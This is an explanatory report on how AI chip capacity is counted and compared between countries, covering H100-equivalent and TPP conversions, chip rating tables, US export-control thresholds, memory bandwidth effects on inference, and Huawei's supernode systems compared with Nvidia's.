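# How AI chip capacity is measured and compared across countries

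## What is counted when countries' AI chips are compared

AI chip capacity is the amount of computing a country or company can do on processors designed for artificial intelligence. Developers need these processors to train AI models and to run them for users, so capacity is one of the main limits on the AI work a country can do. Most comparisons are between the United States and China. No authority publishes a full count for either, so researchers estimate the totals. Their estimates differ partly because the data is poor and partly because researchers choose to count different things.

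### Chips and their speeds

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does very many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI computing and provides much of the public evidence on national capacity.

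Engineers state a chip's speed in operations per second (OP/s), each a multiplication or addition, or in FLOP/s when the numbers are floating-point, the computer's version of scientific notation. Speed depends on how many bits (zeros and ones) the number format uses for each number. Formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computation, as Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have learned to work with less and less precision, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

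Memory and electricity matter too. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory beside the processor that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, feed data to its computing cores. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment in a data centre, excluding cooling and other overheads. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a million chips need about a gigawatt, not counting the rest of the servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of the chips in its sales data at over 10 gigawatts, counting only the chips themselves.

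A chip generation is a family of designs that a company releases together and replaces a few years later. The ratings below, in trillions of operations per second, come from a table of chip speeds that Epoch AI compiled. A dash means Epoch AI's table has no rating for the chip in that format.

| Nvidia chip | Release | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 9.3 | – | – |
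| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 | 620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 4,500 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 160 |

The H100 is about seven times as fast as the P100 when both use 32-bit numbers, and about a hundred times as fast when the H100 uses 16-bit numbers and the P100 uses 32-bit ones. Most of that hundredfold gain came from shorter numbers and from tensor cores, circuits built to multiply the grids of numbers inside an AI model. The rest came from denser transistors and better chip design. The H100 cost about six times as much at release ($34,000 against $5,700), so the hundredfold gain in speed meant that a dollar bought roughly seventeen times as much computing.

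The 2025 chip in the last row is the fastest in the table at 16 bits, but its rating for 8-bit integers is about a quarter of the A100's. Ranking chips by 8-bit integer speed alone would therefore put the newest one near the bottom. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses a chip's peak 8-bit speed in either integers or floating-point numbers, or its 16-bit speed if it has no 8-bit mode.

### The basic sum

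To find a country's capacity, an analyst takes the number of working chips of each model, multiplies it by a performance weight for that model, and adds the results over all models:

capacity = (chips of model 1 × weight of model 1) + (chips of model 2 × weight of model 2) + …

The simplest way to weight a chip is by its rated speed in one number format. Epoch AI divides that speed by the H100's, which gives totals in H100-equivalents.

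Arvia and Belmar are two invented countries. Arvia bought its chips early and has mostly A100s, while Belmar bought late and has mostly B200s. Each chip is weighted by its 16-bit rating from the table above, in thousands of trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Weight | Chips in Arvia | Capacity of Arvia | Chips in Belmar | Capacity of Belmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | 500,000 | 155,000 | 0 | 0 |
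| H100 | 0.99 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 50,000 | 49,500 |
| B200 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 440,000 |
| Total | | 600,000 | 254,000 | 250,000 | 489,500 |

Arvia has 2.4 times as many chips as Belmar, but Belmar has 1.9 times as much capacity. Using the 8-bit ratings as weights barely changes the capacity ratio. With the 32-bit ratings, Arvia has slightly more capacity, because a B200 is no faster than an H100 at 32 bits. Few developers would choose a 32-bit weight for modern AI work, but a reader who sees only the two totals cannot tell which weight the analyst used.

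Real chip counts and capacities differ in the same way. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments to Google rose by about 65% in units but doubled in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, because the average chip shipped was about a fifth more powerful. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 but about two-thirds of the capacity, so its average chip was about twice as powerful, on paper, as the average chip from the other four large designers.

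### Sold, installed or announced

Sales are the chips that change hands over a period, such as a quarter or a year. The installed stock is the chips in place and working on a given date. Adding up past sales overstates the stock, since some chips are still waiting for a building or a power connection and others have failed or been retired. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) warns of the lag between sale and use in its estimates for the chip designer AMD, which count chips made and sold, whether or not customers have switched them on.

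The lag between sale and installation matters because sales are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest quarter would account for about a fifth of all the capacity ever sold, and the latest year for about 60%. Working capacity would then be about a fifth smaller than cumulative sales if chips were installed three months after sale, and more than a third smaller if they were installed after six months.

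Under the same assumption, chip retirement matters much less for the world total, because chips sold more than four years ago would make up only 2 or 3% of it. In a country like Arvia, which has bought few new chips, old ones provide most of the capacity, so an analyst has to find out how many still run.

Announced capacity is a third quantity, and it is much less certain because companies can delay or drop their plans. Staff at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), charted it separately when they used Epoch AI's data on large groups of AI chips (clusters). One chart showed existing clusters up to July 2025, and the other showed planned ones up to 2030. They left China out of the second chart because they had too little information about planned projects there. Merging the charts would have counted unbuilt sites for the United States but not for China.

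### Located, owned or used

A country's AI chips can be counted by location, ownership, or use. A count by location includes the chips that are physically in the country. A count by ownership includes the chips that its companies own, wherever they are. A count by use includes the chips on which its developers train and run their models, including those they rent from cloud companies. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), left policy makers to decide whether computing is domestic when a foreign company owns it or when it is located in another country.

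Suppose the totals for Arvia and Belmar above are counts by ownership. Suppose also that a cloud company from Belmar keeps 80,000 of its B200s in a data centre in Arvia and rents them all to a developer from a third country. Those chips have a capacity of 176,000.

| Count by | Arvia | Belmar | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 254,000 | 489,500 | 0 |
| Location | 430,000 | 313,500 | 0 |
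| Use | 254,000 | 313,500 | 176,000 |

Belmar leads by nearly two to one on ownership but trails on location. The third country has no chips on the first two counts, although its developer can use capacity equal to more than half of Belmar's remaining capacity. Which row to use depends on the question. Location matters for electricity demand and for which government can enter the building, ownership for who can sell or withhold the computing, and use for what a country's developers can build.

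The choice matters in practice because renting is common. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Published totals can also be incomplete. The figure for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out both smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's separate smuggling estimate covers chips that smugglers physically moved into China, so adding it to the first figure still leaves out the rented computing.

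### Who needs the figures, and why no census exists

Forecasters of AI progress want to know the world's total AI chip capacity and how fast it is growing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls these a key factor in the field's ability to do research and to train and deploy models.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports for the US Commerce Department, wrote a weighted sum into law by setting national allocations in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The quota was 790 million TPP per country, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* by the law firm Perkins Coie. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 (2,000 times 8), so the quota equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. The Bureau began to rescind the rule in May 2025,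 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), and it never enforced the quotas.

A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is based on the number of chips shipped. To qualify for more lenient licence review of a chip such as Nvidia's H200, a company must keep its shipments of that chip to China and Macau at or below half of its shipments to US customers. Applicants must tell the government how many units they have shipped to US customers, but outsiders have to estimate the number. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) used an estimate of two million H200s sold and assumed that 85% had gone to US customers, which gave a ceiling of 850,000 for China. If the US share were 70%, the ceiling would be 700,000.

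Governments that plan data centres, power supply or public research computing need to know what they already have. The OECD found in 2023 that no country had sufficient data on its AI computing capacity. In its survey, 27% of respondents measured their own capacity, 22% used some metrics irregularly and 31% did not measure it. The remaining 20% did not know or could not answer.

A census of AI chips would need the cooperation of companies that mostly keep their numbers private. Vendors do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods, as You and colleagues note, and cloud companies are no more open. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents a method for mapping where cloud computing for AI is available, which the OECD now applies by querying providers' public interfaces. The results show which chip models are offered in each zone (one or more data centres) but not how many,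 so a zone with a handful of H100s is classed the same as one with 50,000.

Even with full disclosure, comparisons would still have problems, because many data centres run AI alongside other work and international research projects share machines that no single country can claim. Data on China are especially limited. The Federal Reserve staff treated their figures for China as a lower bound because those figures covered only verified systems.

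Analysts therefore reconstruct the numbers from records made for other purposes. They estimate sales from vendors' financial reports, and customs records help trace where the chips went. They estimate how many chips are installed from lists of known clusters, official national totals, satellite images and power data. They use factory output and memory supplies to estimate how many chips China can make for itself, while most of the evidence on smuggling comes from indictments and press reports. Epoch AI maintains open databases of chip sales, specifications and imports, and its *Geopolitics of AI* collects its studies of individual countries. The other main source is SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that publishes some of its production estimates and keeps others private. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for several inputs, including the number of Huawei chips, so agreement between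 the two is not always independent confirmation.

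## Converting different chip models into one unit

Analysts use two units to add up different chip models. Researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), and US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). Both start from the speeds on a chip's specification sheet, but they treat number formats differently. For one of Nvidia's main recent chips, the results differ by half.

### The two formulas

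Epoch AI calculates H100e in its chip sales data as follows:

H100e of a chip = highest rated speed at 8 bits or more ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

The formula for TPP is:

TPP of a chip = rated speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in the number format

Multiplying the H100's 8-bit speed by the number of bits gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip is half as fast at 16 bits, so 989 × 16 gives almost the same result. Multiplying by the number of bits cancels the speed gained from using shorter numbers, as long as halving the bits only doubles the speed. If a chip's number formats give different results, exporters must use the highest.

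For most chips, dividing the TPP by 15,832 gives the H100e. This conversion is less accurate when a chip is unusually fast in one number format, especially a 4-bit format, because 4-bit performance counts towards TPP but not H100e.

### Thirteen chips compared

The table covers seven Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips from the H100 onwards, two older or slower Nvidia ones, and four Chinese ones. The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, the B300 is also called Blackwell Ultra, and Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. The Siyuan 590 is made by Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer much smaller than Huawei.

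Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. Most are the designers' own ratings, but those for the Chinese chips come mainly from Epoch AI, which gathered them from analysts and press reports. A dash means the chip lacks the mode or there is no good public figure.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 (integer) | 80 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 4,992 |
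| H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 2,368 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.4 | 1.00 | 15,832 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 2.27 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.27 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 | 8.84 | 140,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 | 7.4 | 2.33 | 36,912 |
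| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | – | 96 | 2.9 | 0.66 | 10,672 |
| Ascend 910B | 320 | 640 | – | 64 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 5,120 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,600 (assumed) | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.81 | 12,800 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 8,000 |
| Siyuan 590 | 345 | 512 | – | 80 | – | 0.26 | 4,096–5,520 |

The Siyuan 590's row comes from dividing its 8-bit speed of 512 by the H100's 1,979, which gives 0.26 H100e. Its TPP is 4,096 based on the 8-bit speed (512 × 8) and 5,520 based on the 16-bit speed (345 × 16). These should be nearly equal, and they probably differ because the two speeds come from different sources.

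The B300 is equivalent to 2.27 H100e, its 8-bit speed divided by the H100's (4,500 ÷ 1,979). Its speed multiplied by bit length is 36,000 at both 16 bits (2,250 × 16) and 8 bits (4,500 × 8), but 54,000 at 4 bits (13,500 × 4). TPP uses the highest product, so the B300 has 1.5 times the TPP of a B200 but the same H100e.

Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), one Rubin equals about 34 Siyuan 590s or 59 H20s. Rubin equals four H100s when computing in 16-bit format and nearly nine in 8-bit format. Neither formula includes memory or bandwidth, although both limit how fast many models run, so the H200's extra memory does not raise its H100e figure.

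Huawei's newest chip ranks below its predecessor. The 950DT counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents (H100e) and the 910C as about 0.81, partly because Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon in each chip from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI, in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, thinks Huawei probably did this because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. Epoch's estimates imply that the average Huawei chip fell from about 0.66 H100e in 2025 to 0.59 in 2026, while the number of chips nearly doubled.

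### Errors in the ratings

Some advertised speeds assume sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring weights in a model are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip the zeros and finish in half the time, so Nvidia can quote twice the ordinary, or dense, speed. Most large models do not have zeros in this pattern. Dividing the B200's sparse 8-bit speed of 9,000 by the H100's dense 1,979 gives 4.5 H100e, double the correct figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) avoids this error by using only dense ratings for its dataset of large AI clusters. Exporters must also use dense ratings when calculating TPP.

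Counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a packaged chip, can also double a figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Small print on his slide indicated that he was counting dies. Each Blackwell chip contains two, so the figure meant 3 million chips in the usual sense, as Epoch AI points out. At the B200's weight, 3 million chips come to 6.8 million H100e, while mistaking the dies for chips would give 13.6 million. Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages in at least one product name, a Rubin server rack that it announced as the NVL144 in 2025 and renamed the NVL72 in 2026.

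One product name can also cover several speeds. Nvidia sells most B200s inside GB200 systems, where each chip is rated about 10% higher than a B200 on its own. The same is true of the B300, which is why some tables put its 16-bit speed at 2,500 rather than 2,250. Across 3 million Blackwell chips, a 10% difference adds up to nearly 700,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for all the Ascend chips that Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also has to group the slower B100 with the B200, because Nvidia does not report them separately.

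Published figures for Huawei's chips conflict. The usual 16-bit rating for the 910B is 320 trillion FLOP/s, but ratings for its subvariants range from 280 to 400. Huawei shipped roughly 400,000 chips in 2024, which would equal 113,000 H100e at the lowest rating and 162,000 at the highest. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times using ratings and chip counts drawn at random from their plausible ranges. For all of Huawei's 2024 chips, including some 910Cs, it estimates 180,000 H100e, with a 90% credence interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

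The evidence for the Siyuan 590 is even thinner. Epoch AI uses a figure of 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, taken from a press article. A slide that appears to come from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder gives 345 trillion at 16 bits, which would normally mean 690 trillion at 8 bits. The brokerage Bernstein put the chip's TPP at 4,493, which implies 562 trillion at 8 bits. These figures convert to 0.26, 0.35 and 0.28 H100e per chip, respectively. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of these chips in 2025, so their combined capacity is between 29,000 and 38,000 H100e. That range is wide for an estimate of Cambricon's capacity, but it barely affects the total for China.

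The 910C raises a different problem, because Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for it. In its sales data, Epoch AI assumes that the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as most chips are. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI instead divides the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed. Both methods give about 0.8 H100e. Dividing the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed would give only 0.4, and the roughly 600,000 910Cs that Huawei made in 2025 would count as about 240,000 H100e instead of 480,000. Mixing formats in this way has probably distorted a national total in a widely used comparison of the United States and China.

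### How the format changes the US lead over China

The comparison comes from Pilz and colleagues, who compiled their dataset from public reports. They estimate that it covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. In their totals for working clusters in March 2025, the United States is far ahead in both units, but the size of its lead depends on the unit.

| Unit | United States | China | US lead |
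|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 to 1 |
| H100e | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 to 1 |

(Pilz and colleagues describe the lead as "almost 9 times", which matches neither row.)

The paper converts a cluster to H100e by dividing its speed in the shortest format its chips support (32, 16 or 8 bits) by the H100's 8-bit speed. A cluster of H100s has the same value in both units. If the dataset has only a 16-bit speed for a cluster, its value is halved, as the 910C's would be.

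Roughly 85% of Chinese capacity seems to have been counted without an 8-bit speed, against about 15% of American capacity. Dividing the 16-bit totals by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 920,000 H100s for the United States and 192,000 for China. The published H100e total is 8% lower than this for the United States and 43% lower for China. If none of a country's capacity had an 8-bit figure, its total would be 50% lower, so dividing each drop by 50% gives the estimated shares.

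Some old chips lack a fast 8-bit mode, but there are too few of them to explain the gap. The most likely candidates in the dataset are Nvidia's V100 and two Chinese supercomputer processors, the Sunway SW26010-Pro and the Shensuan-1. Even if all the V100s were in China, the three together would make up at most about a fifth of Chinese 16-bit capacity.

Missing data is a better explanation for the change in the ratio. Chinese announcements often give a cluster's total speed without naming the chips, so nobody can look up the chips' 8-bit rating. Pilz and colleagues describe these gaps in their data but do not connect them to the change, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, 7.7 mostly reflects how Chinese owners report their clusters, and 4.8 is the better estimate of the lead within this dataset.

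The 16-bit ratio is also hard to apply to many Chinese announcements because they omit the number format. A total of 10¹⁸ operations per second corresponds to about 1,000 H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers and about 500 if it refers to 8-bit ones. Any 8-bit totals that the dataset records as 16-bit would overstate China's capacity.

The definition of an H100e can change within one publication. In a table of record-holding machines, Pilz and colleagues divide 16-bit speeds by the H100's 16-bit speed. This puts Summit, a US government supercomputer with about 28,000 V100s, at 3,492 H100e, but the definition they use for countries would put it at about 1,750. They warn that the unit is not standardised and gives only a general sense of scale.

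Growth rates depend much less on the number format. The performance of the leading clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year at 16 bits and 2.6-fold at 8 bits. The rates are similar because measuring growth doesn't require comparing one country's or company's chips with another's, and because most of the new clusters used chips that support both formats.

### Should 4-bit speed count?

H100e leaves out 4-bit speed, which made sense when developers had little use for 4-bit arithmetic. They now use it for inference (running a finished model for users), and Nvidia designs its chips accordingly. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so H100e does not reflect the improvement.

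Including 4-bit speed in the conversion is awkward because the H100 has no 4-bit mode to compare with. One option is to divide the 4-bit speed of newer chips by the H100's 8-bit speed, which makes a B300 worth 6.8 H100s. This treats a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one, which is fair if the developer's model works just as well with the shorter numbers. TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, which makes the B300 worth 3.4 H100s. If 4-bit speed is left out, the B300 is worth 2.3 H100s.

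The choice of number format affects some comparisons between Chinese and American chips more than others. A B300 is 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950DT at 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits. A Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT in both formats, because both chips are twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

The effect on total production is larger than these ratios suggest, because some of Huawei's chips have no 4-bit mode. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e, and Huawei will produce 1.5 million, worth 880,000 H100e, which gives Nvidia a lead of about 26 to 1. Epoch AI says Nvidia's chips will be mainly B300s and Rubins, and a mix of about three-quarters B300s and one-quarter Rubins would add up to 23 million H100e. With that mix, Nvidia's lead grows to about 32 to 1 in TPP, and to about 40 to 1 if each chip is counted at its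 highest speed in any format, including 4-bit. These figures are rough because the real mix will include other chips.

The main argument against counting 4-bit speed is that a chip's fastest mode may go unused. Pilz and colleagues had the same problem with 8-bit speed. Chips had an 8-bit mode in the early 2020s, but few developers trained models with it, so counting it would have made clusters look more powerful than they were in practice. They used 16-bit speed for their analysis of trends, partly because 92% of the clusters had a 16-bit rating. Developers rarely report which format they train in, so outsiders can't easily tell when a new one has become common.

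The 8-bit rating is still the better choice for measuring a country's whole stock of chips. The stock includes many H100s and older chips, and a 4-bit total would have to leave them out or use an invented rating for them. Analysts comparing the chips that companies make in 2026 should also give the 4-bit ratio, because many of those chips will run models for users. Both ratios compare only arithmetic speed, which often limits inference less than memory bandwidth does.

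### Chip thresholds in US rules

The US government uses TPP to decide which chips need an export licence. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the main threshold for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800, or about 0.3 H100s. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the strictest controls if it has enough computing power per square millimetre of silicon. These thresholds appear to still apply, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) does not include a new threshold for single chips in its list of the main changes the Bureau made in November 2026.

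The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is just above the main threshold. The H20, at 2,368, is just below 2,400, where a lower tier of the controls begins for less densely packed chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits, but the US government blocked its export anyway in April 2025.

According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, since January 2026 the government has reviewed applications to export some faster chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200 meets neither. The TPP limit equals about 1.3 H100s, well above any Chinese chip in the table.

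### Limits for data centres and countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security also uses TPP to limit the total capacity of many chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers foreign data centres that rent computing to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if their operators link them to share work.

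The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set country quotas of 790 million TPP. It exempted the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. For some shipments within this group, the final recipient had to certify that it would not pass the chips, or cloud access to them, to anyone outside the group. Above 253 million TPP, the Bureau had to receive the certificate before the first export, according to a summary on JD Supra.

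The table converts each limit into a number of chips.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | B300s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing rented to Chinese companies (2026) | 12 million | 758 | 333 | 222 | 86 |
| Certificate before export (2025, withdrawn) | 253 million | 16,000 | 7,000 | 4,700 | 1,800 |
| Country quota (2025, withdrawn) | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 14,600 | 5,600 |

Fewer than 90 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would reach the 2026 limit, only slightly more than one 72-chip rack holds. The country quota was about 66 times as large, but it would also have allowed fewer chips with each new generation.

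The B300 column shows the effect of counting 4-bit speed. A country that filled its quota with H100s or B200s would have had about 50,000 H100e, but with B300s it would have had only 33,000, because their 4-bit speed used up the quota faster without adding to the H100e total. No country had to choose between them, and the Bureau's November 2026 rule formally removed the quotas.

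## How real performance departs from rated speed

H100e measures the arithmetic a chip could do if it never had to wait. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or software to send them more work. Fleets of 100,000 H100s and 670,000 H20s both count as about 100,000 H100e, but the H20s can read nearly eight times as much data from memory each second, which makes them much better at generating text.

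### Memory bandwidth and the H20

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and does about two operations per weight. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. An H100 reads 3.4 TB per second, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights once. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so with a single user, the H100's arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

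Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each user. The table gives the most tokens per second each chip could generate with this model, assuming the slower of reading and arithmetic limits its speed.

| Users served together | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 57 | 1.18 |
| 32 | 1,550 | 1,830 | 1.18 |
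| 64 | 3,110 | 2,110 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 6,220 | 2,110 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,110 | 0.15 |

The H20 outperforms the H100 up to about 44 users, and doesn't fall to its official rating of 0.15 H100e until around 300 users. The calculation leaves out the stored history of each conversation, which the chip must also read for every token. Users cannot share these histories, so long conversations favour the H20's higher bandwidth. They also favour its larger memory, because after loading the model an H20 has 26 GB left for histories and an H100 has 10 GB.

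Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip reads a prompt (prefill) than when it generates the answer (decode), because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens in one pass. It also matters more in training, which handles large batches of text. For *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu team simulated about 10,000 model designs on Ascend chips and found that, in most cases, arithmetic limited training and memory access limited inference. Too little memory can still limit training. According to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the Chinese delivery company Meituan called memory the main bottleneck when it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips.

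A vendor's claim about "inference performance" can therefore be true of prefill and false of decode. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its Ascend 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of the H20. The 950PR is about 3.4 times as fast as the H20 in 8-bit arithmetic, but its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 TB/s, compared with 4.0 TB/s for the H20. Huawei's claim is plausible for prefill, which it designed the chip for, but the H20 should usually be faster in decode.

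Extra bandwidth improves performance less in practice than in these best-case calculations. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and 41% more bandwidth. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), an independent test, the H200 outperformed the H100 by 10% in inference and 13% in training when both could draw 700 watts. At the lowest power limit, the H200 was 27% slower than the H100 in inference.

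### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

The next table compares two Huawei chips, the 910C and the 950DT, with the H100 and B300. The 910C's price follows from the price-performance figure in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Epoch AI assumed a price for the 950DT because there is no authoritative figure.

| Chip | H100e | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Price | 8-bit trillion OP/s per $1,000 | Bandwidth (GB/s) per $1,000 |
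|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $34,000–44,000 | 45–58 | 77–100 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.81 | 0.94 | $26,000 | 62 | 120 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.18 | $20,000 | 50 | 200 |
| B300 | 2.27 | 2.35 | $40,000 | 113 | 200 |

The B300 offers more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same bandwidth per dollar. The ranking of Huawei's chips also depends on the measure, since the 950DT has 25% more bandwidth than the 910C but ranks below it on arithmetic.

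Production totals can also be compared by memory bandwidth. In an Epoch AI scenario where Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic but 71 times in bandwidth. If Huawei also uses foreign and substitute memory, as Epoch AI expects, switching from arithmetic to bandwidth cuts Nvidia's lead from about 26 times to about 18 times, assuming that Nvidia makes three B300s for every Rubin. The switch helps Huawei less in this case because half of its chips are 950PRs, which have slower memory.

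### Links between chips, and supernodes

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which exchange results at every step, so slow links leave them idle. Links usually matter less in inference, because an operator can run many separate copies of a model on small groups of chips. But they matter more for large mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (experts) and send each token to only a few of them. Operators often spread the experts over many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips.

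Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack, where each can send 900 GB per second to the others but only 100 GB per second to chips outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks at about 400 GB per second each. Nvidia's links are more than twice as fast for a job that fits on 72 chips, but Huawei's are about four times as fast for traffic that would have to leave an Nvidia rack. Traffic between these closely linked groups of chips, called supernodes, slows down by roughly a factor of ten, according to *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

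Huawei argues that buyers should compare such systems rather than single chips. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data moves between servers inside the supernode, so operators can treat all 384 chips as one machine. Huawei can thus make up for weak chips by using more of them and connecting them with fast links. Writing in the Chinese trade press, Tao Ran (2026) argues in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that system engineering has to make up the difference if a single chip cannot beat its competitors. Other Chinese chipmakers have followed Huawei. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by Cao (2026), in *Supernodes hold promise to break China's AI bottlenecks*, see competition moving from chip specifications to links, shared memory and reliability.

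Multiplying the chip ratings by the number of chips gives this comparison with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 307 | 162 | 1.9 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1 |
| Power of the chips alone (kW) | 270 | 72 | 3.7 |

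The speed advantage depends on which rating is used for the 910C. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists about 758 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which gives the supernode 291 in the table's units. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assumes 600 trillion, which gives 230.

The Huawei system's obvious disadvantage is that it does about half as much rated arithmetic per watt, even before counting its network's power use. Cunningham estimates that 42 of these supernodes would draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each, twice as much as the chips alone. The disadvantage may shrink with newer chips. In his model, the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, while the 910C uses about three times as much.

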